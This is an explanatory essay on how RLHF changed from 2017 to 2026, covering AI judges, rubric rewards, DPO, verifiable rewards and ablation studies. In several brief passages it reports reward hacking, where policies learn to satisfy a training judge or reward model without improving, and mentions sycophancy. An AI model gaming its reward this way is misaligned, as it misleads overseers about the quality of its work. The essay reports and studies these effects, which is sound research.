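The three processes of 2017 ran at the same time, and Ziegler and colleagues at first tried to keep that arrangement. In what they called online collection, people judged answers from the latest policy, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. In their offline version, people judged only the original model's answers, before any reinforcement learning began.

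Offline collection worked about as well as online collection for the style tasks, but online collection seemed to matter for summaries. It was also difficult to run, because a fault in any one process stopped the whole run, and by the time the team identified a careless contractor, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. As a compromise, the team recommended collecting a large batch, training on it and then collecting another.

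Stiennon and colleagues trained their contractors closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked throughout the project how often they agreed with the researchers. They agreed 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The team kept revising how it collected data and trained models instead of repeating one fixed cycle, so any one-line description of its method is a simplification.

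Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT involved answers from models that had been through only the imitation stage, although Ouyang and colleagues write that the later stages "can be iterated continuously". In 2017, most of the human judgements had come from watching the policy change.

Anthropic soon brought back frequent feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), published in April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper, describes updating the reward model and the policy about once a week with new human judgements. So in the spring of 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both called their procedures RLHF but differed in how often they updated them with new feedback.

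### What the later versions achieved

With 5,000 comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. They also used 60,000 comparisons to train it to summarise Reddit posts, and it mostly copied whole sentences from the post. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but liked them slightly less than a baseline that copied the first three sentences. The team had told the contractors to penalise mistakes but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate.

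Stiennon and colleagues compared their models' summaries with ones that Reddit users had written. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times as large, trained only by imitation, 43% of the time.

Summary length explained some of the gains, since the models had learned to write longer summaries. Optimizing the policy too hard against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse, even though their predicted score kept rising.

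OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples to help it follow instructions. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. People who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the preferences of the people who trained it. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

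These percentages do not form a trend, because the opponent changed each time: GPT-2, then Reddit users, then GPT-3.

### The four specifications side by side

| | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System trained** | New networks for games and simulated robots | GPT-2 | GPT-3-style models, after imitating human summaries | GPT-3, after imitating example answers |
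| **Thing judged** | Pairs of clips, 1–2 seconds each | Four texts at a time | Pairs of whole summaries | Rankings of four to nine whole answers |
| **Judge** | Contractors, sometimes the researchers | Contractors | Contractors in close contact with the researchers | About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test |
| **Timing of feedback** | Throughout training | Throughout training, or all beforehand | Large batches | Mostly before reinforcement learning |
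| **Optimiser** | A2C for games, TRPO for robots | PPO | PPO | PPO, with extra training on ordinary text |
| **Goal** | Learn a task without seeing its score | Write in a given style; summarise | Summarise Reddit posts | Follow users' instructions |
| **Measure** | The hidden score; videos for new behaviours | How often people preferred the output to a baseline's | How often people preferred the output to a human summary | How often people preferred the output to another model's |

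A2C, TRPO and PPO are all reinforcement learning algorithms that make actions more likely when they lead to higher reward than expected. Switching between them is probably the least important change in the table.

Every row changed at least once, so the RLHF of 2017 and the RLHF of 2022 are different techniques under the strict test, which requires the same steps. But all four versions share a core in which people compare behaviours, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on those predictions. The function of this core is to extend a limited amount of human judgement to behaviour that nobody has judged. In 2017, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and InstructGPT's last stage ran on prompts that no person had labelled. Someone who judges by function has a good case for calling all four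 versions one technique.

That case is weaker when the 2017 results are used as evidence about language models. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick point out that the optimisation methods behind RLHF come from control problems, where success is clearly defined, and that ideas of value in language are much vaguer. The 2017 team could check its reward predictor against a game's real score, but nobody has such a score for a good answer to a personal question. The record of RLHF on language models therefore starts in 2019, and its record as a way to train a general assistant starts later.

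### How the name came to cover the 2017 paper

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues did not yet call their method "reinforcement learning from human feedback". Their paper's title has the phrase "from human preferences". They often mention human feedback, but they use the words "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback" only to describe other researchers' experiments.

The name didn't catch on right away either. Ziegler and colleagues mostly wrote about "reward learning" and "RL fine-tuning", and Stiennon and colleagues about training with "human feedback". In September 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) still described its method as "learning from human feedback" combined with a way of splitting up the task.

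Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers coined the term RLHF later, as an alternative to "preference-based reinforcement learning". The earliest paper they cite for the term is *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021). The name was certainly in use by March 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues used both the full phrase and the abbreviation. Bai and colleagues put the full phrase in their title a month later.

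Ouyang and colleagues also applied the name RLHF to earlier work. They cite the 2017 paper as a source for RLHF, write that researchers originally developed the technique for simple robots and Atari games, and call their own work a "direct application" of it. Christiano and Leike co-wrote both papers, and inventors tend to regard later versions of their method as the same one. So the shared name is not independent evidence of a shared procedure, though the label may still be correct.

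Later writers have followed the same usage. Lambert says the 2017 paper introduced RLHF and credits the 2019 paper with settling much of the vocabulary, such as "reward model" and "KL distance". Kaufmann and colleagues use the term even more broadly, to include learning from corrections, advice about actions and comments in ordinary language. None of the four papers trained its policy on those kinds of feedback.

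## Judging the changes made to RLHF since 2022

By the spring of 2022, RLHF had a name and a settled core of human comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning. Developers have since changed every part of that core. AI systems now do much of the judging, direct preference optimisation removes the reward model, and on some tasks a correctness check has replaced preferences altogether. What remains of RLHF is usually one of several stages in a much longer training process.

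### AI judges in place of people

Anthropic made the first large change in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply them.

In the first stage, which involved no comparisons, the team took a model it had already trained with RLHF to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. It then instructed the model to criticise its answer against a principle and rewrite it. In one example, the model first recommends an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, then rewrites its answer to call this an invasion of privacy and advise against it. The team repeated the criticism and rewriting four times per prompt and trained a new model to imitate the rewritten answers.

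In the second stage, this new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model received them as a multiple-choice question, along with a principle for choosing between them, such as picking what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The team recorded the probability the feedback model gave to each answer, so a comparison could count as 80% for one and 20% for the other.

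The feedback model made 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness. People made the other 135,296 (43% of the total), all about helpfulness. The team trained one preference model (another name for a reward model) on both sets, then followed the same procedure as in RLHF. People also wrote the principles and about a quarter of the harmful prompts, and they judged the finished models. The paper accurately describes the method as one that "partially replaces" RLHF.

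Crowdworkers rated the new assistant as less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, but the test favoured the new method. The workers who supplied those labels often rewarded evasive answers, while Anthropic told the workers in the new test to prefer answers that explained their objection. The team therefore trained the human-label model to one standard and tested it by another, which probably explains some of the difference.

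Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a cleaner comparison at Google. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They trained reward models on human labels or on labels from a large language model, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The AI judge tended to favour an answer because of its position, so they asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and averaged the results. People then judged the trained models:

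| | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Summaries: preferred to the imitation-only model's** | 71% | 73% |
| **Helpful dialogue: preferred to the imitation-only model's** | 63% | 64% |
| **Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless** | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. In the third row, the imitation-only model scored 64%. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They also replaced the reward model with a language model that scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and this worked at least as well.

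The experiment is good evidence that an AI judge could replace people in evaluating summaries of Reddit posts and short conversations. But people can judge both easily, which is also how the researchers knew that the AI's labels were good. The experiment can't show what happens on work that people can't judge.

Developers have since moved further from the original procedure by grading answers against rubrics, which are checklists written for a particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. A second model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

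r(x, y) = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

If a rubric gives an essential criterion a weight of 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, an answer that misses only the important one scores 1.3 / 2, or 0.65. In the version that did best overall, the judge instead reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating.

On a health benchmark, Gunjal and colleagues' models scored 34.8% when trained with human-written rubrics and 35.9% with AI-written ones. The AI that wrote the rubrics had seen a reference answer to each question, which stood in for an expert's guidance. Without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. Human knowledge may therefore still matter, even if it enters at a different point. The gaps are small, however, and the same model judged responses in both training and the final evaluation.

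*Rubric Dropout* (2026) calls rubric grading "a standard way" to train on tasks without checkable answers. It scored models throughout training with two judges, the one that gave the rewards and a stronger one. Both judges' scores rose at first, then diverged as the models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. Reward models have the same weakness, and *CARE* (2026) explains the similarity by saying that the rubric "plays the role of the reward model".

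In terms of steps, Constitutional AI changed the judge for 57% of the comparisons and added a stage before them, while rubric training has no comparisons. The objective is still an assistant that gives the answers people would want. The lineage is also clear, because Anthropic started from its own RLHF procedure and kept most of it.

It is harder to tell whether the newer methods work for the same reason. The appeal of the 2017 method was that people can recognise good behaviour they can't define. A constitution or a rubric requires someone to define it, at least roughly. But "wise, ethical, polite and friendly" defines very little, so the AI judge has to fill in the rest from what it learned from human writing. If its choices match people's, it still extends human judgement to a great many answers, as RLHF did.

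Lambert's rule of thumb for when this might fail is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, but the policy learns consistent ones. Lambert also reports that developers still buy human preference labels, even though each costs a dollar or more in 2026 and an AI label costs less than a cent.

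### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it with a proof that, under certain assumptions, it leads to the same policy as RLHF. The proof shows exactly what the two methods share.

It starts from the objective with the drift penalty. For each prompt *x*, RLHF looks for the policy π that gives the highest average, over its own answers *y*, of

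r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π<sub>0</sub>(y|x)]

where π<sub>0</sub> is the model before this stage of training. Dividing by −β turns this into a search for the lowest average of

log [π(y|x) / π<sub>0</sub>(y|x)] − r(x, y) / β

Now define a new policy, π*, that takes the original model's probabilities and raises those of high-scoring answers:

π*(y|x) = π<sub>0</sub>(y|x) e<sup>r(x, y)/β</sup> / Z(x)

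Z(x) is the sum of π<sub>0</sub>(y|x) e<sup>r(x, y)/β</sup> over every possible answer. It is a normalising term, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With these definitions, the quantity to minimise becomes

log [π(y|x) / π*(y|x)] − log Z(x)

The average of the first part is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical. The second part does not depend on π, so the best possible policy is π*.

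For example, suppose there are only two possible answers, the original model gives each a 50% chance, and their scores are 1 and 0. If β is 1, Z(x) is 0.5 × 2.72 + 0.5 × 1, or 1.86, and π* gives the first answer a probability of 1.36 / 1.86, or 73%. Lowering β to 0.5 weakens the penalty and raises that probability to 88%.

With real language, nobody can calculate Z(x). With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible answers of 100 tokens. DPO avoids the problem by working backwards. Rearranging the definition of π* gives the score in terms of the policy:

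r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π<sub>0</sub>(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Both answers are to the same prompt, so both scores contain the same β log Z(x), and subtracting one from the other removes it:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log [π*(A|x) / π<sub>0</sub>(A|x)] − β log [π*(B|x) / π<sub>0</sub>(B|x)] )

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−t</sup>), which turns any number into a probability. Everything left in the formula is something a computer can calculate. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in place of π* and adjusts it to make the choices people actually made more probable. If *c* is the answer they chose and *j* the one they rejected, the loss for that pair, which training reduces, is

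loss = −log σ( β log [π(c|x) / π<sub>0</sub>(c|x)] − β log [π(j|x) / π<sub>0</sub>(j|x)] )

The policy now does the reward model's job as well, because the ratio of its probabilities to the original model's serves as a score.

In practice the equivalence can fail because the data is fixed. The loss depends only on how much training raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. If training instead halves the probability of the chosen answer and cuts the rejected one's to an eighth, the loss falls by the same amount, although the policy is now less likely to give the answer people preferred. Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which people may never have compared.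 *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that no theoretical guarantee links a lower DPO loss to a higher expected reward.

RLHF has some protection from this, because the policy keeps writing new answers and the reward model scores them. Researchers can give DPO similar protection by collecting new preference pairs from the policy as it changes. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), this iterative version consistently beat DPO trained on fixed data. It trains a separate preference model and uses it to pick the best and worst of the policy's new answers, so it brings back a part that DPO had removed.

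The equivalence can also fail because no real network can represent every possible policy. If the network cannot represent π*, DPO finds the closest match it can, and what counts as closest depends partly on how often each pair appears in the data. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), the resulting policy can rank answers in the opposite order from people and even lower the expected reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that RLHF has the advantage when the reward model can capture people's preferences exactly and the policy is the weaker part, but that RLHF is vulnerable when the reward model is the part that fits badly. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods optimise different objectives whenever one of the equivalence proof's implicit assumptions is false.

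These failures seem modest in typical use. Lambert summarizes several comparisons with controlled data as showing DPO only "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, and the choice of data matters more than the choice between the two methods. DPO spread among openly published models from late 2023, once researchers found that it needed a lower learning rate, and Meta used it for Llama 3.

DPO clearly fails the test of using the same steps. Its objective is the same on paper and roughly the same in practice. Its lineage is very close, since its inventors derived it from the RLHF objective. It works at least partly for the same reason, since it still learns from comparisons. But on fixed data the policy gets no feedback on its own answers to new prompts, which InstructGPT's last stage provided. Iterative DPO restores that feedback, so two developers who both report using "DPO" may differ on the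 point that matters most in judging whether the method still works for the same reason.

### Rewards from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a test. If a maths problem has the answer 5, the policy gets a reward of 1 for answering 5 and 0 for anything else. For code, a program can check the answer by running tests.

Checkable rewards return in one respect to what came before RLHF. The 2017 team hid the games' scores from the agent, and checkable rewards put a score back wherever someone can write one. This removes a known fault of learned preferences. Reward models often give too much credit to long or well-formatted answers, whereas a test of the final answer doesn't score style.

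The newer method shares RLHF's last stage, in which the policy writes answers, gets rewards and is updated. It drops the comparisons and the model that learns from them. Its objective is also different, because a correct answer is not always the one people would prefer. People still choose the problems and supply the right answers, but the method works because their judgement of each new answer is unnecessary, whereas RLHF works by extending that judgement to cases they haven't judged. The method descends only partly from RLHF. Lambert writes that the newer methods build extensively on the infrastructure and ideas of RLHF, and calls RLHF the bridge that led to more investment in reinforcement learning for language models.

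Of the four changes, the switch to checkable rewards is most clearly a different technique from RLHF, and it also has a different name. The two are still easy to confuse because both are called "reinforcement learning". When a developer reports that reinforcement learning made a model much better at mathematics, the improvement probably came from training with checkable rewards, so it shouldn't be counted as a success for RLHF.

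The border between the two is less sharp than the names suggest. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a checkable reward is a rubric with one criterion. If that criterion is "the final answer is 5", checking it takes no judgement. If the rubric has ten criteria and one is "explains the risks clearly", an AI judge has to decide what counts as clear, so the training depends on judgement again.

### One stage among many

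In 2022, RLHF was most of the training a language model received after pretraining. Lambert describes the recipes that developers have since treated as examples to follow, and the table compares four of them.

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Tülu 3 (2024) | DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Recipes that merge specialists (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Imitation** | About 13,000 prompts with example answers | About 1 million examples, mostly written by AI | Over 100,000 reasoning samples at the start; about 800,000 samples later | One shared stage, then more for each specialist |
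| **Preferences** | Rankings for 33,000 prompts; reinforcement learning on 31,000 | About 1 million pairs | Reward models in the last stage | No separate stage in the basic scheme |
| **Other reinforcement learning** | None | Checkable rewards on about 10,000 prompts | Checkable rewards at large scale | Extensive, separately for each specialist |
| **Last step** | Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Reinforcement learning on both kinds of reward | One model learns from all the specialists |

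Imitation data grew most, by a factor of nearly 80 between InstructGPT and Tülu 3. Preference data grew much less than the table suggests, because InstructGPT's rankings already contained up to 1.2 million pairs.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, relied mainly on checkable rewards. It first trained its model to imitate reasoning samples from an earlier experiment, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the results stopped improving. Next it had the model write many answers, kept the good ones and trained on about 800,000 samples, a quarter of them general queries. It used preferences only at the end, when reward models helped improve the general answers.

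In the 2026 recipes, a developer trains several specialist models, such as one for mathematics and one for code, and then merges their skills into a single model. That model generates its own answers, and at each token the training compares its probabilities with those of the relevant specialist. If the specialist assigns a token a higher probability than the model does, training makes the model more likely to produce that token, and if the specialist assigns a lower one, less likely. Xiaomi was the first to document the modern version of this process. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had nine specialists, while DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten. Other developers use different recipes, and Lambert stresses that recipes vary more now than they used to.

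The merging step uses no human judgments and no reward model. Any human preferences in the final model must have come in earlier, either when a specialist model was trained or through data that a preference-trained model wrote.

Lambert describes Tülu 3 as an example of post-training in which RLHF "plays a major role", but no single stage combined reinforcement learning with human feedback. In the preference stage, AI models chose the better answers and DPO trained the model on those choices, so that stage used neither human judges nor reinforcement learning. A later stage used reinforcement learning, with rewards from checkable answers. This is consistent with Lambert's remark in the same book that RLHF has "become synonymous with multiple overlapping approaches". A reader who sees "RLHF" in a description from 2024 or later therefore can't assume that the training included any particular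 step of the 2022 recipe.

The share of a model's behaviour that RLHF explains has also changed. When OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, only a few training stages could have made the difference. If people prefer a 2026 model to its predecessor, the preference stage may explain most of the difference or hardly any of it.

### The wording of developers' own documents

Outsiders have to rely on what developers publish about the best-known commercial models. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the documents for six model families from five companies to see how each had collected and used human judgements.

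OpenAI's disclosures shrank quickly. For InstructGPT, it reported how many contractors it hired, how it screened them, where they lived and what instructions they received. For GPT-4, in 2023, it mentioned collecting more comparisons, some of them AI-generated, for its reward models, but gave no numbers and no new information about the people involved. For GPT-5, in August 2025, Chalkidis found only general statements, such as that OpenAI had post-trained the models to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Pachocki's 2026 essay, which mentions that another AI now usually does the judging, is more informative about OpenAI's method than any of the GPT-5 statements.

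Anthropic's documents changed less. In its 2024 document for Claude 3, Anthropic described contract workers who selected the answers they preferred "to train AI models to align with those preferences", and said it had also used Constitutional AI. Its May 2025 document for Claude 4 had a similar passage about the workers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the training in one sentence. After its initial training, the model went through "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to make its behaviour fit the values in Claude's constitution. A separate passage says that crowd workers help improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

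Neither passage establishes whether Anthropic dropped RLHF or kept it. The first uses the term "post-training", which is broad enough to include RLHF. The second uses "preference selection", which shows that people still choose between answers, but Anthropic doesn't specify there how it uses their choices. It could use them to train a reward model, supply pairs for DPO, check an AI judge, or help staff decide which version of a model to release. The second passage is also about Anthropic's models in general. The Claude 3 document tied workers' choices to training, and the newer one ties them only to improvement. This difference might reflect a new method or just shorter wording.

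A developer's failure to name a method is evidence that it didn't use the method only if it would otherwise probably have named it. That condition doesn't hold here. Chalkidis found that as models became more capable, the documents gave less space to alignment training of every kind and more to benchmarks, red-teaming and new abilities. Developers also have a commercial reason to say little. Lambert notes that much of the industry regards its human preference data as an advantage over competitors.

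### A provisional verdict on RLHF

If a technique survives only when its steps stay the same, the RLHF of 2022 has not survived as the way to train a leading model. In the documented recipes, developers have changed the judge, the learning method, and the training stages before and after RLHF. The older steps are still used as components. DeepSeek R1's last stage included reinforcement learning on preference reward models, and NVIDIA trains some of its Nemotron models that way with a mixture of human and AI feedback.

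Judged by its objective, RLHF has survived in the preference stage, where developers still want answers that people would choose. The term no longer describes post-training as a whole, much of which now aims at correct answers and finished tasks.

Judged by lineage, RLHF has survived without a break, though it has also branched. AI feedback, rubrics and DPO are all arguably its descendants. Methods that use checkable rewards are more distantly related, since they share RLHF's reinforcement learning but not its feedback.

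It is unclear whether these changes preserve the reason RLHF worked, because that reason isn't settled. If RLHF worked because it extended human judgement to many answers that no one had judged, a good AI judge may preserve that, at least on tasks like those in Lee and colleagues' experiment. If it worked because people could recognise quality that they couldn't describe, rubrics preserve less of that. And if most of the benefit came from something else, such as the example answers or the policy's training on its own output, the changes to the judge may matter less than they seem.

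Until someone settles that question, the cautious approach is to distinguish versions of RLHF by their steps and keep a separate track record for each. The record for comparisons made by AI judges then starts in 2022, the one for DPO in 2023, and the one for rubric rewards in about 2025. A developer who cites RLHF's success since 2017 as evidence for their current training method is relying only on that method's descent from earlier versions.

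## Finding which part of a technique produces its results

Developers have changed so much of RLHF that whether it has survived depends largely on whether the newer versions work for the same reason as the old ones. Answering that requires experiments, because comparing specifications can't show which part of a technique produced the result.

Researchers use two basic experiments. In an ablation, they remove one part, leave the rest alone and measure again to test whether the technique needs that part. In a swap, they replace one part and keep the rest to test whether the technique needs the original version of that part. Lee and colleagues did this when they replaced human labels with AI labels. Some parts can be replaced but not removed, such as the reward in reinforcement learning, which can't run without one.

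Suppose developers dropped part of a technique in 2022. If earlier ablations had shown that the technique worked equally well without that part, the record from before 2022 is still evidence about the newer version. If the technique had failed without it, the newer version's success must come from something else, and the older record provides little evidence about that.

### The parts of the 2017 method

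Christiano and colleagues tested six changes to their method. They used artificial feedback calculated from the true score, with 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. They published most of the results as learning curves, which make it easier to see which parts mattered than how much each one mattered.

On some tasks, picking pairs of clips at random worked better than searching for pairs on which the three reward predictors disagreed, so later teams probably lost little by dropping that search. The ablation of the ensemble itself is harder to interpret. A single predictor has nothing to disagree with, so the team also had to pick pairs at random, which changed two parts at once. A fair comparison is between the single-predictor version and the version that kept three predictors but picked pairs at random.

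On the robot tasks, the team also replaced the clips with single frames, and the method then needed many more comparisons to reach the same results. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, and people needed some time to understand even a very short clip.

Another test replaced comparisons with the true total reward for each clip. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than these exact scores, even though a comparison shows only which of two clips is better. The team thought this was probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which made them hard for the predictor to learn. On Atari, where the team had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

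Collecting all the feedback at the start caused the most striking failure. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same rally went on endlessly. The reward predictor had learned only part of the true reward, and the policy was then trained to maximize that part. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback generally has to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

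InstructGPT worked even though its contractors made most of their comparisons before reinforcement learning began, which seems at odds with that conclusion. One possible explanation, which none of these experiments tested directly, is that a reward model trained on early comparisons may stay accurate for longer with a language model than with an Atari agent. An Atari agent starts out acting at random, so clips from early in training look nothing like its later play. A language model already writes fluent answers when RLHF begins, and the drift penalty keeps its later answers fairly close to those. It also starts fresh with each prompt, whereas a game-playing agent's actions can lead it into situations that no one has judged.

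If this is right, continuous feedback and the drift penalty both help stop the policy from producing outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. Developers could then drop most of the continuous feedback without losing its benefit.

### Coding details in two algorithms

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, began as a refinement of TRPO, which the 2017 team used for its robots. Most people credited PPO's better scores to clipping, which limits how much each update gains from changing an action's probability. With the common setting of 0.2, PPO stops rewarding further increases once a good action is 1.2 times as likely as it was before the update.

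Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other features in the standard PPO code that its paper barely described or left out. The code rescales rewards, for instance, and sometimes lowers the learning rate as training continues. The TRPO programs that people had compared with PPO lacked these features. Engstrom and colleagues therefore tested each algorithm with and without such details on three simulated robots, training at least 80 agents for each average score:

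| | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TRPO** | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| **TRPO with the coding details** | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| **PPO without the coding details** | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| **PPO with the coding details** | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| **PPO with coding details but no clipping** | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On Hopper, ordinary PPO beats ordinary TRPO by 470 points. Adding the coding details to TRPO raises its score by 423 points, 90% of that difference. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details easily beats PPO. On Walker, the two algorithms score about the same when neither has the details.

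Removing clipping made little difference on Humanoid, but it lowered performance by about 6% on Hopper and 13% on Walker. The test also favoured the version without clipping, because the team searched for the best combination of details for that version and used the standard set for PPO. So clipping probably helps on some tasks, though less than people generally think.

These results support treating the change from TRPO to PPO as a minor one in RLHF's history. They also mean that "trained with PPO" is an incomplete description, since two teams could both report using PPO but differ in details that matter more than the algorithm. Robot simulations can't show how much such details matter for language models.

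### Data, algorithm and reward model

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested four parts of preference training separately. They started from Tülu 2, an open language model with 13 billion parameters, already trained to imitate example answers. Before preference training, it averaged 56.8 on the 11 benchmarks they used to measure results.

The model was first trained with DPO on 14 sets of preference data. Its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the set, and some sets made it worse. The size of the set mattered surprisingly little, since one with 9,270 examples gave 58.0 and another with 158,530 gave 58.1.

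Next they trained models on five of the data sets with both DPO and PPO. For either algorithm, the best data set beat the worst by 6.3 points. For any one data set, PPO beat DPO by at most 1.2 points, and by 0.7 on average. PPO did better at coding, reasoning and safety but worse at truthfulness.

A better reward model doesn't necessarily make PPO produce a much better model. Ivison and colleagues replaced a reward model of 13 billion parameters with one of 70 billion. When each picked the best of 16 answers from the same model, the larger one raised the average score by 10.3 points and the smaller one by 5.8. But when they used the reward models for PPO, the final average was 62.8 with the larger one and 62.2 with the smaller. Nearly all of that gain came from school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

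The fourth part was the set of prompts the model answers during PPO. Adding more mathematics and coding prompts slightly lowered the overall average, but prompts closely matched to the mathematics test raised accuracy on it to 62% with a large reward model.

Ivison and colleagues rank data as the most important part, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. This ranking depends partly on which alternatives they tried. They compared fourteen data sets, some of them poor, but only two algorithms, both well tuned, so results could vary more with the data than with the algorithm. If they had included a bad algorithm, the choice of algorithm would have ranked higher.

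AI models produced the best data set, UltraFeedback. Training on it with DPO gave an average score of 61.0, compared with 58.1 for the best human-labelled set. The sets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the judges alone. AlpacaFarm allows a closer comparison because it has separate sets of human and GPT-4 preferences. The human set gave 56.2 and the GPT-4 set 56.9, although the GPT-4 set was twice as large. On these benchmarks, at least, human feedback does not seem to be the part of RLHF that produced the gains.

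The PPO experiments also fit the explanation of why batched feedback works. All the preference data existed before training began, the policy started as a competent language model, and the team used a drift penalty and found that its strength mattered. A more direct test would keep the fixed data, remove the penalty and see whether the policy starts to exploit the reward model.

### Gains from random rewards

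The most surprising swap involved checkable rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, several times, changing only the reward. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
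| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced a gain 74% as large as correct rewards did. Anyone who saw only the first row would naturally credit the whole gain to rewarding correct answers.

The same swap had very different effects on other models. Two versions of OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards. On Meta's Llama models, random and wrong-answer rewards generally brought no gain or made results worse.

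Shao and colleagues found that, before this training, the Qwen model already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to more than 95%.

To check whether the code was a cause of the improvement, the team made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered one Llama model's score by 21.6 points. But code can't be the full explanation, because the Qwen model still improved about as much on MATH-500 when the team rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python.

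### Why random rewards might work

The algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. It makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If most of the randomly rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the unrewarded ones, and on average the two effects cancel out. The gains from random rewards therefore can't be explained by the model being right fairly often.

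Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping upsets this balance. GRPO uses PPO's upper limit on a token's new probability, which is usually 1.2 times the old one. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6, but one at 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so the limit never restrains it. Random updates can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. When the team turned clipping off, the reliable gain disappeared, although some individual runs still improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in 2025 but made clipping their main explanation when they revised the paper in February 2026. If they are right, clipping is why random rewards improve Qwen, even though Engstrom and colleagues found it fairly unimportant for robots.

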